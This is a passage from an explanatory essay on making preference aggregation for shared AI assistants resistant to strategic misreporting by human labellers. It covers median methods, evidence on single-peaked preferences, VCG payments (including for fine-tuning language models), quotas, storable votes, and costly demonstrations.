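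Two existing methods for handling labellers who disagree are easy to manipulate. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, uses cautious estimates to look for the behaviour with the highest total value across labellers. Suppose one labeller cares only about brevity and another only about humour. Response A scores ½ on both, while response B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on humour. If both labellers are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has ¾, so the system learns to give A. If the first labeller pretends to dislike humour as much as she likes brevity, A appears to be worth 0 to her, and its total falls to ½. B's total stays at ¾, so the system switches to B, and the value she actually gets rises from ½ to ¾.

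The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to make the worst-off labeller as well off as possible. If the second labeller cares equally about both features, honest feedback leads to A, which is worth ½ to each of them. If the first labeller pretends to hate humour, she appears to be the worst-off under A, so the system chooses B.

Under the total-value method, a single lying labeller can make the group lose nearly all of its welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a case where one response is rich in a feature that matters to nobody, but is also very slightly better for one labeller. She claims to care intensely about the feature, and the method counts her claim as true and selects that response.

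They also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Assuming that values are weighted sums of features doesn't help. If each response has its own feature, labellers can still rank the responses in any order, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. If one labeller dictates the outcome, her favourite response may be worth 1 to her and almost nothing to anyone else, while another response is worth nearly 1 to everybody.

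Methods that use chance do no better in the worst case. Each labeller may have a different favourite that nobody else values, and all may share a second choice they value almost as much. A randomly drawn dictator never picks the shared second choice, and a randomly drawn pair of responses rarely includes it when there are many. But the bound describes extreme cases. With Ana, Ben and Chloe's true values, drawing a dictator at random achieves 80 percent of the best welfare, well above one third.

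Kleine Buening and colleagues escape the bound by assuming that the feasible behaviours form a box, so that the system can raise or lower each feature, on average, without affecting the others. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first finds the weights that best explain each labeller's comparisons (the maximum likelihood estimates, or MLEs). It then puts a margin of error around each estimate and works out every set of median weights that the margins allow. It scores each possible behaviour by its value under whichever of these medians is least favourable to it, and chooses the behaviour with the highest score.

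The result depends mostly on the box assumption, which lets the system adjust each feature freely. The system should then push a feature as high as possible when its median weight is positive and as low as possible when it is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, so each feature becomes a choice between more and less. If the labellers could state their weights directly, the method would amount to a majority vote on each feature, which is strategyproof.

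In practice the system has to estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons, and this creates small openings for lies. A labeller who slightly likes humour may worry that her honest choices will make her look as though she dislikes it. She can reduce the risk by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore guarantee only approximate honesty. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bounds are:

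- gain from lying: at most κ√(*d*/*n*)
- shortfall in average welfare: at most √(*d*/*k*) + κ\**k*√(*d*/*n*)

κ and κ\* are larger when the comparisons give less information about how the system might behave. With 100 features, √(*d*/*n*) is 1 when each labeller makes 100 comparisons and 0.1 when each makes 10,000. Because one term in the welfare bound is multiplied by *k*, each labeller must make four times as many comparisons to keep that term constant when the number of labellers doubles.

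The other term, √(*d*/*k*), is the loss from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks only as the group grows. For three colleagues, the guarantee is therefore very weak, however many comparisons they make. The proof also treats the median as close to the mean in large groups, which is reasonable when tastes vary symmetrically but not when they are skewed. Suppose 70 percent of labellers give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 30 percent give it −1. The median is 0.1 and the mean is −0.23, so the method increases a feature that lowers average welfare. Recruiting more labellers in the same proportions wouldn't correct this.

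The box assumption is also hard to satisfy. A response can't be both very short and very thorough, and Ana, Ben and Chloe can have only one project. If the assistant could do X, Y and Z independently, it would do all three and no one would have a reason to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sums but has people vote separately on each decision the system will face, which is also strategyproof.

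### When the assistant infers preferences

An assistant that learns by watching can also use medians. If the robot gardener described earlier copied the median demonstration instead of the average, the owner who wanted it to spend 40 percent of its time on vegetables would get 30 percent whether she demonstrated 40 or 70. She would therefore have no reason to exaggerate.

For this to work, the principals' true preferences must be single-peaked, not just the assistant's model of them. A program that fits a single-peaked curve to everyone's behaviour will find a peak for everyone and treat whatever doesn't fit as noise. Suppose the assistant has decided that the projects lie in the order X–Y–Z and chooses the median of the favourites it infers. Chloe's true ranking is Z, X, Y, as in the original table. If she behaves honestly, the assistant chooses Y, which is worth $150 to her. If she behaves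 as though she likes X best, it chooses X, which is worth $300 to her, and the group's welfare falls from $1,250 to $900. The assistant sees nothing unusual, because liking X best is consistent with its model.

Forcing people to give single-peaked answers also forces anyone whose preferences have another shape to misreport them. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) considers this option and calls its merits debatable for that reason.

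The designers must also fix the line before anyone reports, rather than let the assistant choose one to fit the reports. Any single ranking fits some line, such as the one that lists the options in that person's order of preference. Penn, Patty and Gailmard (2011), in *Manipulation and Single‐Peakedness*, show that if the rule doesn't use a line fixed in advance, an individual or a group will sometimes gain by lying unless one person dictates the outcome, even when preferences are single-peaked on some line.

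One way to gain by misreporting is to submit a ranking that leaves no line fitting everyone's reports. Suppose Chloe really ranks the projects Z, Y, X, and values them at $550, $300 and $150. The assistant looks for a line that fits everyone's reports and takes the median, but if no line fits, it chooses a project at random. If everyone reports honestly, the assistant chooses Y, which is worth $300 to Chloe. If she reports Z, X, Y instead, she recreates the original cycle, so no line fits, and the random choice is worth about $333 to her on average. Her misreport lowers the group's expected welfare from $1,400 to $1,000.

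### How structured are real preferences?

Economic and political models often assume single-peaked preferences, as Chatterji and Masso (2018) note. The assumption is plausible for some questions, such as the length of a report or the size of a budget, where the options have an obvious order and most people presumably have one ideal amount. For other questions, the options have an order but the preferences aren't single-peaked. People may want a new prison to be as far away as possible in either direction, so their preferences have a dip instead of a peak. *Drawing a Map of Elections* mentions choosing a time for a video call across time zones, where the options form a circle. A circle has no end options for people to rank last, so even the three-way cycle between Ana, Ben and Chloe can occur.

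Large collections of rankings offer little support for the assumption that preferences are single-peaked. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, knew of only one earlier study, by Sui and colleagues, that had measured how close real elections come to being single-peaked. It found that most are far from it. Boehmer and Schaar collected 7,582 more sets of rankings, but these come mainly from sources such as Formula 1 races, Spotify charts and college football, which are a poor guide to what colleagues want from an assistant.

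One voter can keep a group's preferences from being single-peaked. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) describes a large election in which everyone ranks four candidates either *abcd* or *dcba*. If one more voter ranks them *abdc*, no line fits the whole group. But under a median rule on a fixed line, honesty is still the best strategy for everyone whose own preferences are single-peaked on that line, whatever the others prefer. Only the added voter might have a reason to lie. So it is useful to know what share of a group fits a common line.

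List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, measured this share in nine Deliberative Polls. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of citizens spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts, and answers the same questions before and after. The polls asked people to rank the options on 13 issues, from electricity policy in Texas to the future of the British monarchy. For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the most people. Their averages are:

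| Earlier public attention | Issues | Options per issue | Lowest possible share, without ties | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 7 | 4 | 33% | 49% | 63% |
| Moderate | 3 | 4 or 5 | 13–33% | 31% | 42% |
| High | 3 | 3 | 67% | 75% | 74% |

The fourth column matters because some line will always fit part of a group. With three options, a given line fits four of the six possible rankings, so people who answered at random would score about 67 percent. The 74 percent for the widely discussed issues is only about 7 points above that. On the British monarchy, the share was about 65 percent both times. It could fall below 67 percent only because some people ranked options as equal.

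Discussion helped most where the options had a natural order. In New Haven, participants considered how far neighbouring towns should share their tax revenue, from full local control to compulsory sharing. The share of participants whose rankings fitted a single ordering of the options rose from 52 to 80 percent. Across all the issues with enough data, that share rose by 15 percentage points among the better-informed participants and by 5 among the rest. Agreement on first choices fell on nine of the 13 issues, so participants seem to have come to see each question in the same terms while still wanting different answers.

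This is encouraging for an assistant that could invite its principals to talk before asking for their views. But the share after discussion averaged only 61 percent over all 13 issues, and the highest on any issue was 81 percent. Even these figures overstate how well the escape works, because List and colleagues chose each line after seeing the rankings. The best line also changed during the weekend on eight issues, so a line fixed beforehand would probably have fit fewer people's rankings.

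More recently, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, asked Israelis for their ideal division of a public budget and then had them choose between pairs of other divisions. In one poll, one division in each pair was at least as close to the person's ideal on every item and closer on some. Of the 87 people who passed the attention checks, 66 always chose the closer division, and 79 did so at least 90 percent of the time. This supports single-peakedness in several dimensions, but the test was easy because people never had to trade one item off against another.

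People were much less predictable on harder choices, where an option is closer to their ideal on one item but further from it on another. Suppose someone's ideal split is 50, 30 and 20. If she minimises the sum of the differences from her ideal, she will prefer 41–30–29 to 43–40–17. If she minimises straight-line distance, she will prefer 43–40–17. If she judges each split by the item that gets the smallest fraction of its ideal amount, she will prefer 43–26–31 to both. Amster and colleagues tested these three models and two others, and none consistently predicted most people's choices. Fewer than a tenth of participants both treated overspending and underspending alike and gave every item equal importance.

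Whether a budget rule is strategyproof depends on these details. Median rules designed to make the amounts add up can be strategyproof for people who judge a budget by its total distance from their ideal. Maximising the product of everyone's satisfaction is strategyproof for people who judge a budget by the item that gets the smallest fraction of their ideal amount. An assistant that divides its time among several projects would need to know which description fits its principals before choosing a rule, and most of the people Amster and colleagues polled fitted neither.

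## The case for payments, in money or in votes

If an assistant can charge its principals, Ana, Ben and Chloe may value projects X, Y and Z however they like, as long as each person's satisfaction equals the value they place on the chosen project minus what they pay. Economists call such preferences *quasi-linear*. With payments, the assistant can charge more for a large claim than for a small one, which it can't do with a ballot.

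### Why a Groves payment makes honesty the best strategy

Charging each person what they said the chosen project was worth to them can give people a reason to understate its value. If the assistant picks the project with the highest reported total, Ben could report $351 for Y instead of $700, still get Y, and save $349.

The economist Theodore Groves found a better rule in 1973. The assistant still picks the project *k* with the highest reported total, *r*₁(*k*) + *r*₂(*k*) + *r*₃(*k*), where *r*₁ is Ana's report, *r*₂ is Ben's and *r*₃ is Chloe's. But Ana's payment depends on what the others report. She receives *r*₂(*k*) + *r*₃(*k*), plus a term *h*₁ that may depend on Ben's and Chloe's reports but not on hers. If *v*₁(*k*) is her true value for the project, she ends up with

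*v*₁(*k*) + *r*₂(*k*) + *r*₃(*k*) + *h*₁.

Ana can't affect *h*₁, so she wants the project that maximises the sum of the first three terms. The assistant maximises the same sum with *r*₁ in place of *v*₁. If she reports honestly, the two sums are identical, so lying can't get her a project she prefers. This holds whether or not Ben and Chloe are honest, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

If *h*₁ and its counterparts for the others were zero, the assistant would have to pay the three $2,500 in total. Edward Clarke had proposed a cheaper version in 1971, in which *h*₁ is minus the highest total that the others could have had without Ana. Each person then pays the loss they impose on the others. William Vickrey had used the same idea for auctions in 1961, so economists call this the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* or VCG mechanism. In our example, honest reports lead to Y and these payments:

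| | Best total for the other two | Their total under Y | Payment | Value of Y minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 850 (from Y) | 850 | 0 | 400 |
| Ben | 800 (from X) | 550 | 250 | 450 |
| Chloe | 1,100 (from Y) | 1,100 | 0 | 150 |

Only Ben changes the result. Without him, the assistant would do X, which is worth $250 more than Y to Ana and Chloe together.

If Ana alone inflates her value for X to $1,600, X wins with a total of $2,000. Ben and Chloe get $400 from X instead of $850 from Y, so Ana pays the $450 difference for a project worth $500 to her. She nets $50 instead of $400. A smaller exaggeration wouldn't reduce her payment, because her report affects only which project wins, not what she pays for it.

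The others' reports in effect set Ana's prices at $0 for Y, $100 for Z and $450 for X. In the proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a person's menu had to contain either every project or only someone else's favourite. With prices, Ana can choose from every project without being a dictator, because she must pay what her choice costs the others.

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that if honesty is a dominant strategy and the assistant always picks the project with the highest total value, the payments must have Groves's form. Designers can choose only the *h* terms. Holmstrom (1979) proved that this remains true when designers can rule out some values in advance, as long as the remaining values are smoothly connected. For example, it holds if they know that no project is worth more than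 $1,000 to anyone.

### The money has to leave the group

If the assistant shares Ben's $250 equally, Chloe has a reason to exaggerate. Everyone would get about $83 back if she reported $300 for X. If she reports $500 instead, Y still wins, but Ben appears to be depriving the others of more, so his bill rises to $450 and her share to $150.

A different choice of *h* terms can't solve this in general. Suppose only Ana and Ben share the assistant, and they have to decide whether it should take on an extra task. Let *W* be the total value of the better decision. Under any Groves payment, an honest Ana ends up with *W* + *h*₁ and an honest Ben with *W* + *h*₂. If no money enters or leaves, their payoffs must add up to *W*, so

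*W* = −*h*₁ − *h*₂.

Here *h*₁ depends only on Ben's report and *h*₂ only on Ana's. Ana and Ben can each gain or lose $100 from the task, so there are four cases. If both gain, *W* is $200. If one gains and the other loses, *W* is zero because the two amounts cancel out. If both lose, *W* is zero because the assistant declines the task. If *W* were the sum of a part set by Ana's report and a part set by Ben's, its total over the cases where both gain and both lose would equal its total over the two mixed cases. The first total is $200 and the second is zero, so *W* can't be such a sum.

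In *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism for Making Optimal Public Decisions*, Walker (1980) studied settings that include quasi-linear preferences and showed that any strategyproof mechanism in them falls short of the best result "virtually everywhere".

The loss can be large. Y is worth $1,250 to the three, but Ben's payment leaves them with $1,000, which is what they would get on average if the assistant picked a project at random. Whether this counts as waste depends on who receives the money. If Ana, Ben and Chloe work for a company, the company can keep it. The recipient can be anyone whose income none of the three cares about. If Ben's payment went to a charity that Chloe supports, she would again have a reason to inflate it.

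Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 how to keep the money in the group by replacing the requirement that honesty be a dominant strategy with a weaker one. Suppose Ana and Ben must answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the assistant should post a daily summary. For each of them, independently, a yes is equally likely to mean gaining $200, gaining $100, losing $100 or losing $200. The assistant follows whoever claims to care more, and tosses a coin if they disagree and claim to care equally. Without payments, both would always claim that $200 was at stake.

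Under this method, each person pays for the average effect of their claim on the other. If Ana claims a $100 preference, Ben can expect $62.50 from the decision. If she claims a $200 preference, he can expect only $25. So anyone who claims a strong preference pays the other the difference, $37.50, and if both do, the payments cancel out. A strong claim raises Ana's chance of getting her way from 62.5 to 87.5 percent. That increase is worth $50 to her if her preference is strong, which is more than the payment, and $25 if it is weak, which is less, so she does best to be honest.

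But the fee is right only on average. If Ana knows that Ben is mildly opposed, claiming a strong preference raises her chance of getting her way from 50 to 100 percent. That is worth $50 to her even if her preference is mild, so she would pay the $37.50 and exaggerate. The method works when the two hold the same beliefs about each other, the assistant knows those beliefs, and each expects the other to be honest. These conditions are hard to meet among colleagues who talk every day.

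### What else payments can achieve

The Groves rule maximises total value, but designers who want something else have few alternatives. Kevin Roberts showed in 1979 that if at least three outcomes are possible and people may hold any values, payments can make a rule strategyproof only if it chooses the outcome with the highest weighted total value. Each person's weight is fixed, and each outcome may also get a fixed bonus. Economists call such a rule an *affine maximiser*. A dictatorship is the extreme case in which one person has all the weight.

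This family doesn't include the rule that protects the worst-off person. Suppose Ben values X at $300 and Y at $500. If Ana values X at $400 and Y at $290, the worst-off person gets $300 under X and $290 under Y, so the assistant chooses X. If she instead values X at $500 and Y at $310, the worst-off person gets $300 under X and $310 under Y, so it chooses Y. The assistant switches from X to Y even though Ana's preference for X over Y has grown from $110 to $190. She will report honestly in the first case only if X costs her at most $110 more than Y, and in the second only if it costs her at least $190 more. Her own report can't change these prices, so no payments can make her honest in both cases.

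### Unequal wealth and unwelcome charges

A common objection to payments is that rich people can offer more. If Chloe earned as much as Ben, she might be willing to pay $1,000 for Z, and Z would beat Y by $1,300 to $1,250. If so, the assistant chooses Y because Chloe is poorer, not because she cares less.

Unequal wealth can also undermine honesty, because it makes the quasi-linear assumption false. Suppose Chloe can spend at most $300. If the others' reports made Y free, X very expensive and Z $350, an honest report would get her Z, which she couldn't pay for. She could avoid this by reporting $450 for Z instead of her true value of $550. But if Y were free, X cost $100 and Z cost $260, an honest report would get her Z, worth $290 to her after payment, while the lower report would get her X, worth only $200 after payment. Her best report depends on what the others report, so she has no dominant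 strategy.

Designers can give poorer people more weight, which Roberts's theorem allows if the weights don't depend on what people report. Doubling Chloe's weight, for example, would tie Z with Y at 1,400. Alternatively, an employer can give each person the same work budget and let them spend whatever is left on training or equipment, so that personal wealth matters much less.

Some people will object to any charge, and friends planning a holiday may not want one of them to buy the destination. A defender of VCG can answer that Ben isn't buying influence but paying for the loss his wishes cause the others, and that people who don't change the result pay nothing. But Ana and Chloe, who bear that loss, don't get the money. Chloe gets the project she likes least and no compensation, because compensating her would encourage her to overstate her loss. This seems easier to defend between departments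 that already bill each other than among friends. VCG also relies on people acting alone. *Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1979) proved that no choice of *h* terms stops groups from manipulating the mechanism together.

### Payments based on inferred preferences

VCG needs a dollar value for every option, which people may find hard to supply. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) therefore infer the values from people's choices. Their main example is an electricity grid that pays households to change how much heating or cooling they use. A household may not know what a colder bedroom costs it in dollars, but it can say which of two schedules it prefers.

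The planner first asks each household *K* such questions, chosen to be as informative as possible. As in the median method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, it estimates each household's weights on *d* known features from choices that follow the exponential formula, which for pairs is called the Bradley–Terry model. It then computes the VCG allocation and payments as though these estimates were honest reports.

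Suppose one household considers giving false answers. Its own answers don't affect the estimates of the others' costs, so the Groves argument still applies, except that the planner maximises an estimate of the household's satisfaction instead of the real thing. The household can therefore gain at most the error that the planner would have made, had the household been honest, in estimating the difference in its cost between two allocations. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, this error is at most

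*d* / √*K*.

Four times as many questions halve the limit. The guarantee doesn't depend on whether the other households are honest.

When the planner has to allocate energy repeatedly, it alternates between periods of asking questions and increasingly long periods of using what it has learned. While asking questions, it pays a flat fee that doesn't depend on the answers. Over *T* rounds, the most a household can gain from lying grows in proportion to *T*^(2/3), so the average gain per round shrinks towards zero.

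Landolt and colleagues tested the method on simulated households that answered as though their costs were higher or lower than they were. After 1,000 questions, the largest gain from lying in any run was $0.03 under VCG and $0.22 when the planner paid households their estimated costs. The simulated liars used only four fixed exaggerations and understatements, but the theorem covers any pattern of false answers. The simulation can't show whether real households choose as the formula predicts.

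*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies payments to training language models. A provider fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as the departments of a company. Each group submits its size and a *reward model*, a function that scores possible responses. The provider trains the model to maximise the total score across all members, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Scaling the scores, for example so that each group's favourite response gets 1, stops a group from gaining influence by multiplying all its scores.

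The scaling doesn't make groups honest. Sun and colleagues prove that without payments, a group can always gain by lowering its lowest score, whatever the other groups report, as long as that score is positive and the group doesn't score every response the same. If the lowest score is already zero, they show that some other lie is very likely to help, at least under commonly used penalties.

Suppose there are two groups of one person each. The first scores response A at 1 and B at 0.5, and the second scores them the other way round. The original model gives A and B equally often. Let the penalty be half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The results for the first group are:

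| First group's score for B | How often the model gives A | Value to the group | Payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 50% | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| 0 (false) | 73% | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

Without a payment, the group would lie. The payment is a VCG payment that also counts the training penalty, so the group pays both for the other group's loss and for moving the model away from its starting point. These payments also remove the incentive to overstate a group's size. Sun and colleagues prove that, for widely used penalties, any other payments that work differ from these only by an amount the group's report doesn't affect.

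Calculating the payments takes a lot of computing, because the provider has to work out what model it would have trained without each group. With ten groups, that means ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can compare the final model with versions it saved during training, which takes almost no extra computing but no longer guarantees honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may leave the provider paying a group instead of charging it.

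They also ran experiments with Llama 2 7B, a small language model now several generations old. In one, the first group wanted harmless answers and the second wanted funny ones. In another, the groups cared about the quality and the faithfulness of summaries. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating how much its scores differed from the other group's, but after the payment it was better off reporting honestly in every case. No people took part, so the experiments confirm that the temptation to misreport exists in real training, but they don't test whether people would understand the payments and respond to them.

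Unlike the median method, payments work even if the system can't adjust each feature independently, and they let the provider seek the highest total score across groups. But Sun and colleagues note that their payments rely on adding up these scores and so don't apply to MaxMin-RLHF, which aims to help the worst-off group.

### When the assistant's model is wrong

Asking more questions reduces errors from too little data, but it doesn't correct a wrong model. Suppose the assistant assumes that everybody chooses equally carefully, but Ana is five times as careful as it assumes. She picks her preferred option so reliably that she appears to care five times as much as she does. The assistant estimates her values at $2,500 for X, $2,000 for Y and $500 for Z. If it has judged Ben and Chloe correctly, X beats Y by $2,900 to $2,850, and Ana gets X and has to pay $450.

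Ana nets $50, but Y would have given her $400 with no payment. She therefore has a reason to choose more carelessly than usual, so that the assistant stops overestimating her values. If she succeeds, she gains $350, and the group's welfare also rises by $350, from $900 to $1,250. The two gains match because a Groves payment gives Ana the others' estimated value in addition to her own true value. As long as the assistant has judged the others correctly, she can gain from misleading it only if the group gains too. Without payments, she could gain from misleading an assistant with a wrong model even if the group lost.

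Landolt and colleagues propose measuring carefulness directly. The assistant has Ana choose between two offers of the same project with different amounts of money, and records how often she takes the larger amount. If she takes an extra $100 about 73 percent of the time, each $100 multiplies her odds of choosing an offer by 2.7. She could inflate the assistant's estimates of her values by sometimes taking less money to seem careless, but VCG prices make that as unprofitable as any other exaggeration.

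Other errors are harder to fix. Ana's value for a mixture of tasks may not be a weighted sum of the features in the model, or it may change from month to month. If nothing she does leads the assistant to the right values, her best behaviour depends on the prices she faces, and therefore on the other principals. Landolt and colleagues leave guarantees for wrong models as an open problem. Sun and colleagues give a partial guarantee. If the scores the provider uses differ from the group's reported scores by at most ε for every response, a group of *w* members can gain at most 2*w*ε by lying. For a group of 50 and an error of 0.01, the maximum gain is 1, which is the value of a perfect response to a single member. But someone has to know that the error is that small, and checking it would require independent evidence of what the group wants.

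### Quotas instead of money

People who share an assistant for a long time can give up influence over one decision to gain influence over another. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005, published 2007) shows that such trades can replace money almost completely if there are enough decisions.

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree on two yes-or-no questions. Winning the first is worth $200 to Ana and $100 to Ben, and winning the second is worth $100 to Ana and $200 to Ben. If the assistant takes the questions separately, both claim to care strongly each time, and it tosses a coin for each question. On average, each person gets half of what is at stake for them, or $150. If each may claim a strong preference on only one question, each picks the one that matters more to them, wins it, and gets $200. The assistant never has to judge whether Ana's $200 matters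 more than Ben's, so differences in wealth don't affect the outcome.

Across *K* decisions, the assistant requires each person to claim each kind of preference as often as they would be expected to have it. If Ana cares strongly about half of all questions, she must claim a strong preference on exactly half of the *K* decisions. The assistant then treats the claims as true.

Ana could still use her strong claims on questions she cares little about, but she would give up influence where it matters more to her. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove a general version of this for any target rule that is *efficient*, meaning that no other rule would make somebody better off on average without making anyone else worse off. If Ana swapped her claims between questions, the overall mix of claims would stay the same, so Ben would do just as well on average. If the swap helped Ana, it would therefore produce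 a better rule than the target, which is impossible if the target is efficient.

Sometimes the quota forces people to lie. Ana is unlikely to care strongly about exactly 50 of 100 decisions, so on average she has to misstate about four. In 12 decisions, a year's worth of monthly projects, she has to misstate about 1.4 on average, or 11 percent. With *K* decisions, the share of forced lies shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as *K* grows, people can get close to the target result by being as honest as the quota permits, whatever the others do. With three or more people, this requires the assistant to check for claims that look coordinated and replace them with random ones.

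Others can do little to harm a person who is honest here, though honesty is not quite a dominant strategy, because some lie might still bring a small gain. The result also holds when decisions come one at a time, as long as people are patient enough to care about later ones.

The quota can lead a principal to lie more often than it requires. Suppose Ana is the only principal for three months, and the assistant expects each project to be her favourite once. She actually likes X best in the first two months and Y in the third, so she could meet the quota with one lie, by claiming Z in the second month. But if Z would be worth only $100 to her that month, and Y $400, she may prefer to claim Y in the second month and Z in the third. These two lies are better for her than one as long as Z is worth less than $300 below Y in the third month. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson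 and Kattwinkel, 2022) uses an example of this kind to correct the original theorem. The number of lies can exceed the minimum by a fixed factor, but their share still shrinks to zero as the number of months grows, so the theorem's main conclusion still holds.

More seriously, the assistant has to know the right frequencies. If Ana cares strongly about 80 percent of questions and the quota is 50 percent, she must understate her preference in about 30 of every 100 decisions, however many there are. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Linking Mechanisms*, stress that setting the correct quota takes precise knowledge of these frequencies. In a later version, *Quota Mechanisms*, they give an upper limit on the errors that quotas cause over a finite number of decisions, and prove that no mechanism without payments can guarantee a lower one. They also show that quotas, unlike the method of d'Aspremont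 and Gérard-Varet, still work when people have different beliefs about each other.

An assistant might try to learn the frequencies by watching its principals before setting the quotas, but if Ana knew this, she could treat every early question as urgent to get a larger quota later. A company could avoid this by using records from similar teams, if it has any, or by giving everyone the same quota, though that will fit some people badly.

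### Votes that people can save

Storable votes, a scheme from the economist Alessandra Casella's 2005 paper of the same name, don't require the assistant to know any frequencies. In the paper, a committee meets regularly to decide yes-or-no questions. Each member gets one vote per meeting and can use it or save it for later. Casella had in mind the governing council of the European Central Bank, which meets regularly to set interest rates.

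Suppose Ana and Ben face two questions in a row. Each question is worth anything from a $200 loss to a $200 gain to each of them, with all values equally likely. Each knows how much they care about the first question but not yet about the second. Casella shows that the dominant strategy is to vote on the first question if their gain or loss from it would be at least $100, the average size, and otherwise to save the vote. In her model, ordinary voting achieves 75 percent of the benefit the pair would get if the assistant knew their values, and storable votes achieve 84 percent.

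With three people, the scheme can backfire. Suppose Ana and Ben use their votes on the first question and Chloe saves hers. Chloe then has two votes on the last question, as many as the other two together. She will use both even if she hardly cares, because they are worth nothing afterwards. If Ana and Ben both oppose her, the vote is tied and she has an even chance of winning, though they may care more. Casella finds that storable votes do slightly worse than ordinary majority voting with three or five people, two questions and evenly spread values. They do better over more meetings, or when most questions matter little and a few matter a lot.

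People can benefit from storable votes without calculating the best strategy. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) found that participants tended to spend more votes on questions they cared about more, though not exactly as theory prescribes. The groups still did almost as well as predicted.

Storable votes and the simplest quotas work best on questions with two answers, where nobody has a reason to lie about which side they prefer. If the assistant let Ana, Ben and Chloe save votes for a monthly choice among X, Y and Z, Ana would again have to consider voting for Y to stop Z. Quotas can handle three projects in principle, but the assistant would have to know how often each possible set of values occurs.

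Storable votes may be most useful to someone who is regularly outvoted. If Ana and Ben always agree and Chloe always disagrees, she loses every ordinary majority vote. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) shows that a minority can win occasionally by saving its votes for the issues it cares about most. The majority can usually still win when it also cares strongly about an issue, so the group loses little overall and sometimes gains.

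## The case for trusting what principals reveal through their own work

A VCG payment keeps people honest by charging them for the losses their stated preferences impose on others. Work can have a similar effect without payments. If Ana spends a month on project Y to persuade the assistant that Y is her favourite, she loses a month on X, which is worth more to her. Fickinger and colleagues base their escape from the theorem on this loss. They call a setting *collegial* when people earn a large enough share of their rewards through their own actions, and they argue that people then have no reason to mislead a robot that learns from their work. This escape requires no dictator, no payments and no limits on how people rank the options.

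### What a misleading month costs

In the proofs so far, people cared about a demonstration only for its effect on the robot. Fickinger and colleagues add the value of the work itself. The first person now chooses her demonstration *d*₁ to maximise

β*R*₁(*d*₁) + *R*₁(*g*(*d*₁, *d*₂, …)).

*R*₁(*d*₁) is what her own work is worth to her, and *R*₁(*g*(*d*₁, *d*₂, …)) is what the robot's later action is worth to her. The *work weight*, β, is how much she cares about the direct result of her own work relative to the robot's action.

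β equals α/(1 − α), where α is the weight that Fickinger and colleagues use in their earlier paper. They note that the weight on the work grows with the number of demonstrations a person gives and shrinks with the number of times the robot acts afterwards. If all months count equally, three months of observed work followed by one month of the assistant's time gives a β of 3, and one month of observed work followed by a year gives 1/12.

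Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each spend a month on one project while the assistant watches. It treats each person's project as a vote and breaks ties at random. If Ben works on Y and Chloe on Z, Ana's payoffs in dollars are:

| Work weight β | Ana works on X (honest) | Ana works on Y (misleading) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 333 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 583 | 600 |
| 1 | 833 | 800 |
| 2 | 1,333 | 1,200 |

Working on Y makes the assistant's project worth about $67 more to her but costs her $100β, so she no longer gains from it once β exceeds 2/3. She has no reason to mislead the assistant in any other case. If one of the others works on X, her honest work makes X win, and if both work on the same other project, that project wins whatever she does. Ben and Chloe had no reason to vote falsely even when voting was free, so when β is above 2/3, honest work is a dominant strategy for all three.

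Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a complete outcome now includes everyone's own work, and a high β limits how people can rank such outcomes. Someone with a high enough β prefers to do her favourite work whatever the assistant does next.

### How large the work weight must be

Fickinger and colleagues give two bounds on β that are meant to cover every mechanism. If all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M*, they state that β > *M* is enough. If rewards can be any numbers from 0 to *M*, β must exceed *M*/γ, where γ is the smallest difference in reward between anyone's best action and an inferior one.

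The paper gives no proof, but the argument is short when each person takes a single action. A person who does inferior work loses at least γβ. The robot's action is worth between 0 and *M* to her, so she can't gain more than *M* by influencing it. If γβ is greater than *M*, she loses more by misleading the robot than she could gain. With whole-number rewards, γ is at least 1, which gives the simpler bound.

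In our example, *M* is $700 and γ is $100, the gap between Ana's values for X and Y, so a β above 7 is enough. Replacing *M* with the difference between each person's values for their best and worst projects tightens the bound. This gives (500 − 100)/100 = 4 for Ana, 1.2 for Ben and 1.6 for Chloe, so a β above 4 makes all three honest under any mechanism. Under plurality, the threshold is only 2/3 because Ana has much less influence than she would under the most easily manipulated mechanism.

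The whole-number bound depends on how finely people distinguish between options. If they rate projects from 0 to 10, their own work must count for more than ten times as much as the assistant's action, and if they rate them from 0 to 100, more than a hundred times as much. A finer scale allows a second choice to be almost as good as the favourite, so people lose very little by doing misleading work.

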